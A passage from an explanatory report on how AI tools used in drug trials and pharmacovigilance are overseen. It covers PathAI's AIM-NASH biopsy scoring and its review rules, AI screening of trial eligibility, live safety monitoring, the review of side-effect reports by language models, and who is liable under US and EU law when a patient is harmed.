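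Such disagreements are common. In one of PathAI's validation studies, pairs of pathologists scoring the same biopsies without AI agreed on the fat score 70% of the time, on fibrosis 62%, on ballooning 56% and on inflammation 45%. This inconsistency can hide a real drug effect, particularly in a small trial. Sponsors can enlarge the trial or have a panel of three pathologists read every biopsy, but both are expensive.

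PathAI had 76 pathologists mark features on slides and used the resulting 116,346 annotations to train models that find fat, inflammation, ballooned cells and scar tissue. Further models turn the areas these models mark into scores. They learned from scores by ten liver pathologists and estimated how far each pathologist tended to score high or low, so that the final score could exclude those tendencies.

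### What the pathologist can reject

PathAI's *AIM-NASH Algorithm for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-Alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2023), the user manual, and EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) describe the same basic workflow:

1. A laboratory stains two slides from the biopsy and scans them.
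2. AIM-NASH scores the four features and colours them in on the image: yellow for fat, light blue for ballooning, green for inflammation and orange for fibrosis. The pathologist can switch the colours off.
3. The pathologist checks that the sample and the scan are good enough, looks for signs of other diseases, and reviews each score against the image.
4. If the pathologist is within one point of the tool on every feature, they record their agreement and sign.
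5. If they differ by two points or more on a feature, a second pathologist reviews it. If those two can't agree even after discussing the case, the first pathologist's score is final.

Step 4 gives the pathologist less power than it seems to. Suppose a patient has a second biopsy after a year of treatment, and AIM-NASH scores ballooning as 1 where the pathologist would have scored it as 0. If inflammation is low, the patient's disease has resolved by the pathologist's score but not by the tool's. Because the two scores differ by only one point, the tool's score stands and the pathologist signs for it.

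Ballooning is scored 0, 1 or 2, so when the tool gives a 1, no pathologist can differ from it by two points. They can still reject the slide because of its quality or because they see another disease, but the two-point rule doesn't let them send the score to a colleague just because they think it is wrong. The tool gave a 1 to about 40% of the biopsies in one set of validation slides.

PathAI has a good reason for the rule. If pathologists could change every score by a point, they would bring back much of the inconsistency the tool is meant to remove. The EMA accepts this reasoning and leaves the procedure after a rejection to each trial's protocol. But the rule fits awkwardly with the FDA's statement that pathologists are "fully responsible for final interpretation". A pathologist can fairly answer for the quality of the sample and for any gross error in a score, but it is harder to see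 how they can answer for a one-point difference that the workflow requires them to accept.

The EMA reports one-point disagreements with the tool in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and two-point disagreements in fewer than 2%. A sponsor could learn more from the one-point disagreements by having the pathologist record their own score each time, even when the tool's score is kept. Comparing those scores between the drug and placebo groups could reveal the same kind of bias as in the tumour-scan example.

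### What the validation study found

*Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool* (Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reports PathAI's test of the whole workflow on 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed trials. The corresponding author works for PathAI, but the FDA and the EMA helped design the study.

Two expert pathologists independently scored each biopsy, with a third to break ties, and their consensus served as the reference. At least three pathologists from a separate group of eight scored each biopsy without AI, and one of six other experts scored it with the AI tool AIM-NASH.

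The researchers measured agreement with the reference using a weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement they observed with the disagreement they would expect by chance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed difference ÷ average difference expected by chance)

If two readers differ by 0.4 points on average, and would differ by 1 point if somebody shuffled their scores at random, the kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. PathAI set out to show that readings with AIM-NASH were at most 0.1 worse than unassisted ones. The EMA's document also gives results for the tool without any pathologist:

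| Feature | Pathologists without AI | AIM-NASH alone | AIM-NASH with a pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fat | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

AIM-NASH clearly helped with inflammation and ballooning, the features that pathologists find hardest, and made almost no difference to fat and fibrosis. But adding an expert pathologist to the tool improved agreement by 0.003 or less for three of the features and by 0.017 for fibrosis (last two columns). Such small gains aren't surprising when the pathologist can change a score only after a large disagreement.

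The kappas suggest that the pathologist works mainly as a quality inspector and contributes little to the accuracy of the scores. Inspection is still useful, but the kappas don't measure its value. A slide that the pathologist rejects as unreadable drops out of the comparison. The kappas also don't measure the benefit of noticing that a patient has a different liver disease.

The study also measured how well pathologists agreed with one another on about 79 slides. With AIM-NASH, pairs of pathologists agreed almost perfectly, with kappas between 0.906 and 1. Without it, the kappas ranged from −0.047, slightly worse than chance, to 0.735. Most of this improvement probably comes from the workflow, because two pathologists who both accept the tool's score automatically agree with each other.

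AIM-NASH is more consistent than people, but not perfectly consistent. It gave the same score 93% to 96% of the time when technicians scanned the same slides on three different days. Across three laboratories, agreement fell to between 85% and 91%, and only the agreement on ballooning was convincingly above the 85% target. The software always gave the same answer when run five times on the same image, so the variation came from the scanning. A sponsor that uses several laboratories therefore has to standardise their work as well as the model.

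The EMA notes that AIM-NASH and one pathologist are meant to replace a panel of three, so a panel is a better comparison than a single pathologist. Pulaski and colleagues therefore compared assisted readings with the combined scores of a second panel. The panel agreed better with the reference on fibrosis (0.72 against 0.65) and fat (0.75 against 0.68), while the assisted readings did slightly better on ballooning (0.56 against 0.53). The differences were within the margin PathAI had set. A sponsor that gives up its panel saves money and gains consistency, but may lose a little accuracy on fibrosis, the feature that best predicts how patients fare in the long run.

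Two other weaknesses could affect a trial. AIM-NASH was 9.3 percentage points better than unassisted pathologists at recognising patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, but 8.6 points worse at excluding everyone else, so a trial that recruits only those stages might enrol more people who don't qualify. Very few of the samples had mild disease, with only 0.9% showing no fibrosis and 0.8% no inflammation. An effective drug should move patients towards these scores, so PathAI has tested the tool on very few samples of the kind that matter most in a successful trial. The company has promised to collect more.

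### The conditions for using AIM-NASH

The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on 27 February 2025, with these conditions:

- Sponsors may use the tool in phase 2 and phase 3 MASH trials, to select patients and to measure outcomes that depend on biopsies.
- A single central pathologist reviews the output. They confirm that the sample is usable, look for additional findings, and accept or reject each of the four scores.
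- The laboratory scans the slides with one particular model of scanner, the Aperio AT2.
- The opinion covers only the locked version of the tool. PathAI may need a new qualification after a major change.
- A company that applies to sell a drug has to document every change to the tool since the qualification, including minor ones, and show how well it performed.

The EMA also advises sponsors to check whether the drug's apparent effect differs between slides that AIM-NASH mainly scored and slides that went to two pathologists. Its opinion does not cover using AIM-NASH to diagnose cirrhosis as the final outcome of a long trial.

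The condition about changes makes the drug company responsible for work that only PathAI can properly do. If PathAI corrects a fault halfway through a three-year trial, the drug company has to explain the correction in its application, so it needs a contract that requires PathAI to provide the details. The EMA acknowledges that nobody has yet solved the problem of models whose performance declines over time, and calls its own approach a pragmatic alternative.

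The FDA's announcement of 8 December 2025 says that the pathologist reviews the whole slide image and the tool's outputs before accepting or rejecting the scores. PathAI's *A New Path Forward* adds that the FDA's qualification covers enrolment in phase 2 and 3 trials and biopsy endpoints that support accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit. Neither agency has cleared the tool for diagnosing patients in ordinary care.

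In written answers that the EMA published, PathAI said the aim was to help the pathologist and to "replace fully manual scoring". Its blog post shows why sponsors might want that. The WAYFIND trial tested semaglutide with two other drugs in patients with MASH cirrhosis. The trial failed to show an improvement in fibrosis when pathologists scored the biopsies by hand, but showed one when PathAI scored them with its AIM-NASH tool. The company concludes that the trial would have succeeded if the sponsor had planned to use the tool from the start.

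The rescoring can't establish whether that is true. PathAI sells the tool, and nobody knows which set of scores better predicts how those patients will do. Letting a sponsor pick the better of two readings also makes a false positive more likely. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of looking effective on each reading, it has up to a 10% chance of looking effective on at least one. The trial's protocol therefore has to name the reading method before anyone sees the results. However, the EMA looked at several rescored trials and found that the tool didn't always make the drug look better. One trial of pegbelfermin reached statistical significance only with AIM-NASH, whereas in a semaglutide trial the lower doses looked less effective than with the original scores.

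### Finding eligible patients

Finding an eligible patient for a trial can take much longer than scoring their biopsy slide, because hospital staff may have to read years of notes to check a dozen criteria. A database query can find everyone over 50 with a diagnosis of heart failure, but it can't find everyone whose doctor described a symptom in free text, such as "breathless on the stairs again".

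Unlu and colleagues at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham built a tool called RECTIFIER to screen patients for clinical trials. It retrieves the relevant passages from a patient's notes and has a large language model answer a question about each eligibility criterion. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation–Enabled GPT-4 for Clinical Trial Screening* (2024), they compared it with study staff on the records of 1,894 patients, using an expert's review as the reference. The tool identified 92.3% of the eligible patients and correctly excluded 93.9% of the others, compared with 90.1% and 83.6% for the staff.

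If 200 of 1,000 patients were eligible, a tool with those rates would put forward about 185 eligible patients and 49 ineligible ones. Staff would have 234 records to check instead of 1,000. They would probably remove most of the 49 ineligible patients, but would never see the 15 eligible patients the tool had missed.

The same group then ran a randomised comparison, *Manual vs AI-Assisted Prescreening for Trial Eligibility Using Large Language Models* (JAMA, 2025). The researchers searched hospital records for possible participants in a heart failure trial and randomly assigned the 4,476 people they found to manual or AI-assisted screening. In the manual group, staff read the records themselves. In the AI-assisted group, RECTIFIER screened the records first, and staff confirmed the eligibility of the patients it selected before anyone contacted them. Staff found 458 eligible patients with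 the tool and 284 without it. The trial enrolled 35 people from the AI-assisted group and 19 from the manual group.

Since the researchers assigned patients at random, both groups should have contained about the same number of eligible people, so the difference reflects patients whom the manual screeners missed or hadn't reached yet. Speed probably explains much of it, because someone who has to read every record gets through fewer of them. Faster screening helps a trial that is recruiting slowly, but the difference isn't evidence that the AI judges difficult cases better than a nurse does.

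Screening is also only a small part of the enrolment problem, since fewer than one in ten eligible patients joined the trial in either group. The rest may have declined, been hard to reach or had some other obstacle, and a faster search does not address any of these.

The human check is strong for patients on the list. Staff can open the record, find the sentence the tool relied on, and reject the patient without asking anyone, and the investigator who enrols the patient checks again. Correcting a mistake at this stage usually takes a few minutes. Staff don't check patients left off the list unless they also sample the records the tool rejected. These omissions can distort a trial as well as slow it down. If the tool needs detailed notes to recognise heart failure, it will tend to miss people who rarely see a doctor, and the trial will provide less evidence about how the drug works in them.

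### Watching the data as they arrive

Many large trials have an independent data monitoring committee that checks whether the drug is harming patients. Its members are physicians and statisticians who don't work for the sponsor. They can see results for each treatment group, which the sponsor and the investigators can't. The committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and the sponsor decides.

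The committee usually works with old data. Site staff enter results into the trial's database, monitors compare the entries with patients' records, and the sites answer queries about any mismatches. An independent statistician then prepares tables for a meeting, which may take place only every few months. Investigators report serious adverse events faster, one case at a time, but the delay can still hide a pattern across patients, such as slightly raised liver enzymes in 30 people, none of them ill enough to prompt an urgent report.

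The FDA is testing real-time trials through demonstrations and a pilot in 2026. In these trials, results reach the agency while the trial is running instead of long after it ends. Much of the routine work can be automated. Software can copy laboratory values from hospital records, convert them to the trial's format, check for impossible entries, and raise an alert when a measurement crosses a limit people set in advance. A language model can search the notes for side effects. Physicians still have to judge whether the drug caused a reaction, and people still decide whether to stop the trial.

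Faster data would help the committee most with common, measurable harms. If a drug raises liver enzymes within two weeks, a committee that sees the pattern in the first month can recommend a lower dose before the trial enrols another 200 people. But more frequent data also bring more false alarms. If eight patients in a trial die from causes unrelated to the drug, there is still a 14% chance that six or more of them were taking it. A committee that checks the count every day is more likely to see such a split at some point than one that looks once, at a planned time, and it then has to decide whether the split is due to chance.

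Repeated testing can also produce false signs of benefit. If a drug does nothing, a single test for benefit at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one rises to about 14%, and with 20 tests to about 25%. Statisticians therefore require much stronger evidence early in the trial. Under one widely used rule with five planned tests, the first requires a p-value below about 0.000005, and the last a p-value below about 0.04. A sponsor can therefore have a live data feed without invalidating the trial's statistics, as long as it decides in advance when anyone may act on an apparent benefit and how strong the evidence must be. Safety monitoring needs more flexibility, because a committee should not wait for the next scheduled review to respond to a run of deaths.

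Live data can also weaken the committee's independence. Its members see the results for each group so that nobody else has to. If the sponsor's staff can watch a dashboard, they may guess from a typical side effect which patients are on the drug, even without labels. They might then change which patients they recruit or how they manage them. The risk is smaller in an early trial where everybody gets the drug and knows it. In a large blinded trial, the sponsor should let only the committee and its statistician see results by group. If those results also go to the FDA, the agency and the sponsor need to agree beforehand on who at the FDA may see them and what happens if a reviewer there is alarmed but the committee isn't.

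Recent data are also often incomplete. A hospital's software may record an admission to its own wards within minutes but learn about a death at home weeks later. The live count would then include most of the recent admissions but few of the recent deaths. The committee would need to know how long each kind of event usually takes to appear, and the technical team is best placed to tell it. A demonstration could easily show that data arrive quickly and intact. But to find out whether participants are safer, the FDA would have to compare how soon committees with and without live data recognise the same harm, and how often they stop a trial without good reason.

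### What the signer can check

| Task | What the person can examine | What they can change | What they can easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a biopsy with AIM-NASH | The original image | A score, if they disagree by two points or more | A consistent one-point error |
| Confirming a patient's eligibility | The patient's record | Any proposal, freely | Eligible patients whom the tool never proposed |
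| Monitoring a trial | Mainly summaries by treatment group | The recommendation to continue, change or stop | Events that never reached the summary |

The pathologist has the best evidence of the three because they examine a scan of the tissue itself. But the workflow limits how they can act on what they see, so their signature mainly confirms that the slide was usable and that the score wasn't badly wrong. The coordinator works from a record that other people wrote, which may be incomplete, but can reject any patient for any good reason. The coordinator's approval of a patient on the list is therefore more meaningful than the pathologist's approval of a borderline score.

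The committee has wide freedom in what it recommends but is the least able to check the information it receives. Its recommendation depends on case counts that someone else is responsible for. If the software fails to recognise "passed out in the kitchen" as fainting, the summary might show 4 cases in the drug group when there were 12. The members could discuss those 4 cases carefully and still reach the wrong conclusion.

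The committee's few part-time members can't read thousands of patient records, so before each meeting the independent statistician could have a physician who doesn't know who got the drug read the full records of a random sample of patients and compare the events in them with those in the database. If the software had missed two thirds of the fainting episodes, even a modest sample might reveal it, provided it included enough patients who had fainted. The committee should see the result on the first page of its report, before the tables that depend on it.

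## How is AI overseen in drug safety monitoring?

A trial's monitoring committee finishes its work when the trial ends, but some harms appear only later. If a reaction affects one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people will probably include no cases. Companies and regulators therefore keep collecting reports of side effects for as long as a drug is on sale, a practice called pharmacovigilance.

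The volume of safety reports is a major reason for using AI. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which has published guidance on drug safety since the 1980s, asked a group of regulators, companies and academics, Working Group XIV, how AI should fit into this work. The group's final report, *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), describes a regulator that holds more than 28 million reports and receives about 8,000 new ones a day.

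### The path of a side-effect report

Suppose a doctor in Lisbon tells a drug company that a 71-year-old woman developed jaundice three weeks after starting a new drug and spent two nights in hospital. The woman's daughter also phones the company about it. Staff turn each account into a standard report, which is valid if it has an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected reaction and a suspected drug.

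| Step | What AI can do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Find possible cases in journals and on social media, translate them | Safety staff |
| Extract the facts | Fill in the patient's age, the drug, the dates and the test results | Safety staff, who correct the entries |
| Remove duplicates | Score how alike two reports are | Mostly software, though medical reviewers can correct it when they study a series of cases |
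| Code the report | Match the reporter's words to standard terms | Safety staff, or software alone for simple terms |
| Judge seriousness and cause | Suggest an answer | A safety physician |
| Search for patterns | Flag side effects that turn up unusually often with a drug | A safety physician, who decides what to investigate |

A doctor's report in Portuguese first needs translating. In one of the CIOMS examples, a company and its supplier built an AI translator that cut the effort of translating Portuguese by about 30%. Fewer than 10% of its outputs now need correcting, but the supplier's translators still check every one, and the company checks a sample of the finished reports. The team also tracks a score for how closely the wording matches a human translation. A good score can't replace human review, because two sentences can match almost word for word and have opposite meanings, such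 as "The patient had a seizure" and "The patient had no seizure."

Another company tested GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, on extracting facts from reports. Staff had to correct an average of 2.4 of 69.4 entries per report, and the company estimated that the tool saved about 20 minutes per report. Many wrong entries would do little harm. But if the model dated the jaundice a month too early, the jaundice would seem to have started before the woman took the drug, and the physician might rule out the drug as the cause.

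The software should then recognise that the doctor and the daughter described the same patient. If it misses the match, the case is counted twice, and if it wrongly matches two different patients, one is left out of the count. An early version of the regulator's software found 77% of the known duplicate pairs among vaccine reports but only 13% among reports on biological drugs. Nearly all the pairs it flagged were real duplicates. The developers have since greatly improved the software, and by July 2025 it had screened more than 30 million reports.

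Coding affects what people can find later. The daughter said that her mother "turned yellow", which staff or software might code as "jaundice" or as "yellow skin". If similar reports are split between the two terms, each group looks smaller than it should.

The review *Large language models-powered agentic AI design and implementation in pharmacovigilance* (2026) defines a report as serious if the patient died, was in danger of dying, needed hospital care, or suffered a disability, a birth defect or another serious medical event. A physician also judges whether the drug could have caused the event, considering the timing, the patient's illnesses and any other drugs. One company trained a model on 50,000 of its physicians' past judgements and tested it on 20,000 others. The model found 90% of the cases that the physicians had linked to the drug, and the physicians had also linked 78% of the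 cases that the model linked. These figures measure how well the model imitates this company's physicians, who may be wrong, since physicians often disagree about cause.

The last step compares many reports. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the drug's reports that mention the event ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

If 40 of a new drug's 1,000 safety reports mention jaundice, compared with 1% of reports on other drugs, the ratio of the two rates is 4. If 20 of the 40 are duplicates, removing them lowers the ratio to about 2. Even a high ratio doesn't prove that the drug causes jaundice, because doctors may prescribe it to people who already have liver disease.

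AI can also help dismiss false alarms. For the migraine drug galcanezumab, researchers built a system that looked for reports in which the patient had also taken another drug known to cause the same event. It dismissed between 13% and 20% of the alarms, depending on the comparison drug. This saves physicians time, but finding another possible cause doesn't rule out galcanezumab, since both drugs may have contributed.

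### Tests of language models on safety reports

*The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (Hakim, Painter and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that translated Japanese side-effect reports into English. The drug company GSK paid for the study and employed most of the researchers. Two safety experts independently reviewed each of 210 translations, and a senior expert settled their disagreements.

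The model got at least one drug name wrong in 59% of the translations, at least one date or time wrong in 60%, and at least one adverse event wrong in 66%. The experts judged that about 13% of the translations had errors that would change how someone interpreted the case. The model was small and is now old, so its error rates are weak evidence about current models. The automatic safeguards that the researchers built around it are of more lasting interest.

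One safeguard looks for documents that aren't side-effect reports, by measuring how much each document differs from past reports. Given one real report and one unrelated document, it would rate the unrelated one as more different about 80% of the time.

Another check compares the drug names in the original report with those in the translation. If a name appears in only one of them, the system holds the report back for correction. In a random sample of 20 cases, this caught every drug name that the model had invented. That is encouraging, but with so few cases, the true miss rate could still be 14% or more. The check can also miss a misspelt drug name if the correct spelling appears elsewhere in the report. It worked less well for adverse events, where it found many mismatches even in human translations, perhaps because people often describe symptoms in ordinary words.

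Hakim and colleagues give a good reason to block invented drug names before a reviewer sees them. A reviewer who corrects the error may still remember the drug later as if it had been in the report.

The third safeguard scores the model's uncertainty using the probabilities it assigns to the possible choices for each word. The score is low if one choice has nearly all the probability, and high if many choices are about equally likely. Clinically accurate translations tended to score higher than bad ones, the opposite of what one would expect. The researchers suggest that the model may have been overconfident in the cases it was more likely to get wrong.

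Errors can be harder to spot when a model searches a whole database. In another test that CIOMS describes, GPT-4 turned safety scientists' questions into database queries. It succeeded 8% of the time when it had only the database's structure, and 78% of the time when it also had a document explaining the company's terms and data. A faulty query can still return a believable number, and a scientist who can't write queries would struggle to notice the error.

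The systematic review *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* suggests that language models may be closer to practical use for narrow tasks with checkable answers, such as finding labelling errors, than for reasoning about drug safety on their own. Screening journals for side effects could be another such task. Glaser, Raghu and colleagues report in *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* that safety teams still do this screening mostly by hand and that language models can reduce the work.

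### How CIOMS matches review to risk

Like the FDA and the EMA, CIOMS recommends closer monitoring where a mistake could do more harm, and it describes the FDA's grid as one way to rate the risk. It also asks companies to consider how likely a failure is and how easily someone would detect it. For example, software that searches a very large database for duplicates will miss some, usually with little effect on patients. Companies are rarely late to notice a very serious reaction to a drug that millions of people take, but such a delay could be disastrous.

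CIOMS generally wants some human oversight of every system. A company that runs a major step with nobody in or on the loop should justify this with a risk assessment and have other protections. The regulator's duplicate-detection software doesn't fully meet this standard. It processes too many reports for people to confirm the results, and CIOMS notes that a solid quality assurance plan is "not yet in place". The project began before CIOMS issued its advice, and the regulator is planning periodic audits.

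The amount of review can change over time. A company might check most outputs when it introduces a system, then check fewer, or check them in less depth, if the system meets targets set in advance. If the system starts to label serious reports as non-serious, staff could review everything it labels non-serious until they understand the fault. After an update, they should concentrate on outputs the change could affect.

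CIOMS gives no acceptable error rates or sample sizes because it expected detailed rules to go out of date quickly. One company could therefore cut its checks from 100% of reports to 20%, and another to 0.5%, and both could cite CIOMS. That makes it especially important to set the targets before anyone sees the results.

### Every report, a random sample or the uncertain ones

Suppose AI processes 10,000 reports and 1% of them contain a serious error. The table assumes that each check takes ten minutes and, optimistically, that reviewers never miss an error.

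| What staff check | Reports | Hours | Errors they can expect to find, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every report | 10,000 | 1,667 | 100 |
| A random sample | 200 | 33 | 2 |
| The most uncertain reports, if the score is good | 1,000 | 167 | 80 |
| The most uncertain reports, if the score is useless | 1,000 | 167 | 10 |

Checking every report is the only method here that could correct all the errors. It makes sense for a new system, but it takes almost a year of full-time work for every 10,000 reports. Real reviewers would also find fewer than 100 errors, because people are more likely to miss very rare errors, as CIOMS warns.

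Checking a random sample takes much less work, but it can miss an uncommon error altogether. If 1% of reports contain a serious error, the chance that a sample of 200 includes none of them is 0.99^200, or about 13%. Even when the sample has no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 150 bad reports in 10,000.

Even if staff find two errors, 98 remain in the reports they didn't check. The sample mainly measures the error rate, and it protects patients only if someone then looks for the cause of the errors. If both errors came from handwritten forms, for example, staff should check all the handwritten forms.

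A company can make the same 200 checks more effective by choosing which reports to sample. The most dangerous error is often a serious report that the model labels non-serious. Suppose all 100 errors are of this kind and the model has labelled 6,000 reports non-serious. If staff draw the whole sample from those 6,000, the chance of missing every error falls from 13% to about 3%.

Checking the reports that the model marks as uncertain can be very efficient, but only if those are the reports with translation errors. The table's figure of 80 errors depends on an uncertainty score that identifies them well. With a score like the one Hakim and colleagues tested, staff might find fewer errors than in 1,000 reports chosen at random, because they would be checking the better translations. They couldn't discover this from the uncertain reports alone, so they also need to check a random sample of the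 reports the model is confident about.

A sensible arrangement would combine these methods. A physician could review every report of a death or a life-threatening reaction. Other staff could check the uncertain reports and a random sample of the rest, with extra checks on reports labelled non-serious.

### Why the FDA sees little of this in advance

The FDA and the EMA examined AIM-NASH before they accepted it for use in trials. AI that processes side-effect reports usually gets no such review. The FDA explains in a footnote to its draft guidance that companies generally don't submit their procedures for monitoring safety after approval. They keep the procedures and show them to the agency on request, for example during an inspection.

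The FDA also acknowledges that some uses of AI don't fit any of its existing meeting types. A sponsor can bring a model used in a trial to a meeting about the drug it is developing, but a system for processing reports may cover all of a company's drugs and not be tied to a single application. The agency therefore lets companies work through its seven steps for these systems without consulting it first. They can discuss the technology with the FDA through its Emerging Drug Safety Technology Program, which doesn't advise on whether a system complies with the rules.

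A drug company remains responsible for monitoring and reporting side effects, whatever technology it uses. This gives it a reason to be careful, but an outsider may not look at the system until long after an error. An inspector will then depend heavily on the company's records, which should include each version of the model, the size and results of every sample, and the reasons for each reduction in checks. The inspector could also ask for the original text of 200 reports that the model labelled non-serious and have a physician read them.

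## Who answers when a patient is harmed?

An inspector who finds a fault in a company's records can make the company correct it, but can't compensate anyone the fault has already injured. Suppose a 40-year-old teacher takes part in the trial of Drug A. A software supplier's model labels her low risk. The investigator, who works for the hospital, approves the label, and she goes home. That night she has the life-threatening reaction. Hospital staff could have treated it within minutes, but the ambulance takes 25 minutes to reach her, and she is left with brain damage that ends her career.

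A patient harmed in a clinical trial may get some money without proving that anyone was at fault, if the trial has a compensation scheme. Otherwise, she has to show that somebody was careless or that a product was defective. The rules differ greatly between the United States and the European Union.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

US law doesn't require sponsors to compensate injured participants, as *The Quest for Compensation for Research-Related Injury in the United States* (2021) points out. The sponsor and the hospital only have to tell participants whether any compensation is available. In practice, companies that sponsor trials nearly always agree to pay for treatment. David Peloquin, a lawyer who has worked for drug companies, told Undark in *For Volunteers Harmed in Clinical Trials, an Imperfect Safety Net* (2023) that the company decides who qualifies but tends to err on the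 side of paying. The company usually doesn't cover lost wages. If the teacher earned $60,000 a year and would have worked until 65, she would have to recover $1.5 million in lost wages some other way.

The sponsor may even dispute whether it must pay for her treatment. *In Undark Magazine David Peloquin Discusses Compensation for Injured Research Subjects* (2023), from Peloquin's law firm, Ropes & Gray, describes the usual promise as covering injuries "caused directly by the product under study". The drug caused the reaction, but the sponsor could argue that the delay caused the brain damage. A sponsor that uses AI to send people home should promise to cover injuries from any procedure in the protocol, not only from the drug.

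EU law is more generous. Under Article 76 of the clinical trials regulation, each country must have a system, such as insurance, that compensates participants for any damage that results from taking part. Going home early was part of the trial, so the teacher wouldn't have to separate the effects of the drug from those of the delay. German law requires the sponsor's insurance to pay even if nobody is legally at fault, with cover of at least €500,000 for a death or permanent incapacity, though that might still be less than she has lost.

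### What she would have to prove to show negligence

Participants in US trials can sue, because a consent form cannot make them give up the right to claim for negligence. They would have to show that someone owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the proper standard, and injured them as a result. European countries have their own versions of these requirements.

The patient's case against the investigator looks strong if the audit trail shows the investigator approved the label after nine seconds. But the investigator's lawyer could reply that a careful review wouldn't have helped, because her laboratory values were normal. Suppose tests show that careful physicians catch only two in eight of the model's dangerous errors. A proper review would then have had a 25% chance of saving her, and US courts generally require a chance above 50%. Some states allow a claim for the lost chance itself,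 which might let her recover a quarter of her losses. Oddly, a physician who skipped the review is easier to defend when the review was unlikely to help. The defence fails if her record mentioned a bad reaction to a similar drug, which any physician who opened it would have seen.

The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence. It may also have been negligent itself, for example if it gave the investigator 700 records to review and two minutes for each. The sponsor wrote the protocol that sent low-risk participants home. If the sponsor knew that physicians caught few of the model's errors and still relied on their review, that would be strong evidence against it. The sponsor might argue that its duty was to inform the investigator, since US courts often let drug companies meet their duty to warn patients by warning physicians. That argument is weak if the sponsor withheld the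 test results.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a directive that would have helped people claim compensation for harm involving AI, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly sets duties companies must meet before anyone is harmed, and doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation.

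### Software as a product

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, and the injured person may not have to show that its maker was careless. In many US states, someone who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. The teacher's expert could rerun the model with a more cautious cut-off, so that it labels 600 people low risk instead of 700, and check whether the teacher would have stayed in hospital. The supplier might respond that the sponsor chose the cut-off, or that software is a service, not a product. US courts have disagreed about the second point.

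The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), settles that question. It covers products first marketed or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May from 9 December). Software counts as a product, and under the directive's explanatory recitals, a company that provides an AI system counts as a manufacturer even if the system runs in the cloud.

The teacher would have to prove that the model was defective and that the defect injured her. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. A model that wrongly labels 8 of 700 people low risk won't necessarily fail that test. But a supplier can't make an unsafe product acceptable just by adding a warning, and it has to allow for users' foreseeable lapses of concentration. Relying on physicians to read 700 records attentively could therefore be risky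 for a supplier.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim:

- If her claim is plausible, a court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the model broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm. This includes failing to keep logs that the law requires.
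- If technical complexity makes a defect or its link to the injury excessively difficult to prove, she only has to show that it is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The supplier can try to rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. But it generally can't avoid liability by showing that a software update it controlled introduced the defect later.

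Article 13 is the most important provision for human oversight. If a defective product and somebody else's mistake both contributed to an injury, the manufacturer still owes the injured person full compensation. The supplier therefore can't pay the teacher less on the grounds that the investigator should have caught the error. It could still argue that the model wasn't defective, because it was safe enough for use with a competent reviewer.

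National law, not the directive, still governs the investigator's own carelessness. Under the directive, the sponsor could be liable as a manufacturer if it built the model for its own use. So could the hospital if it substantially modified the model, for example by retraining it on its own patients' data. An academic hospital that uses a free model outside any commercial activity may fall outside the directive.

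| Claim against | In the United States | In the European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Treatment costs if it promised them; otherwise she must show negligence | The trial's insurance for injuries from taking part; negligence; product liability if it made the model |
| Investigator | A careless approval, and that careful review would probably have kept her in hospital | Similar, but the details depend on national law |
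| Hospital | Its employee's negligence, or its own in staffing or choosing software | Similar, plus product liability if it substantially modified the model |
| Software supplier | Negligence, or a defect if the court treats software as a product | A defect, an injury and a link between them, without proof of fault |

### Which countries have adopted the directive

Countries must pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and many are late. By late summer 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

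Germany's parliament has since passed the new law, in the week of 8 October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Austria had published a draft for comment, but its government had not introduced a bill in parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. If the teacher lived in Austria, she might therefore have to rely on the older rules, which courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could.

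The national laws will also differ. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered a defect, and that Hungary limits this defence for medicines. Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to get the benefit of the doubt in technically complex cases.

The 1985 directive, which doesn't mention software, still applies to products marketed before 9 December 2026. Sponsors often freeze a model for the length of a drug trial, so a trial that runs until 2029 with a version marketed before that date could stay under the old rules throughout. A substantial update would bring the model under the new rules.

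### Contracts and insurance

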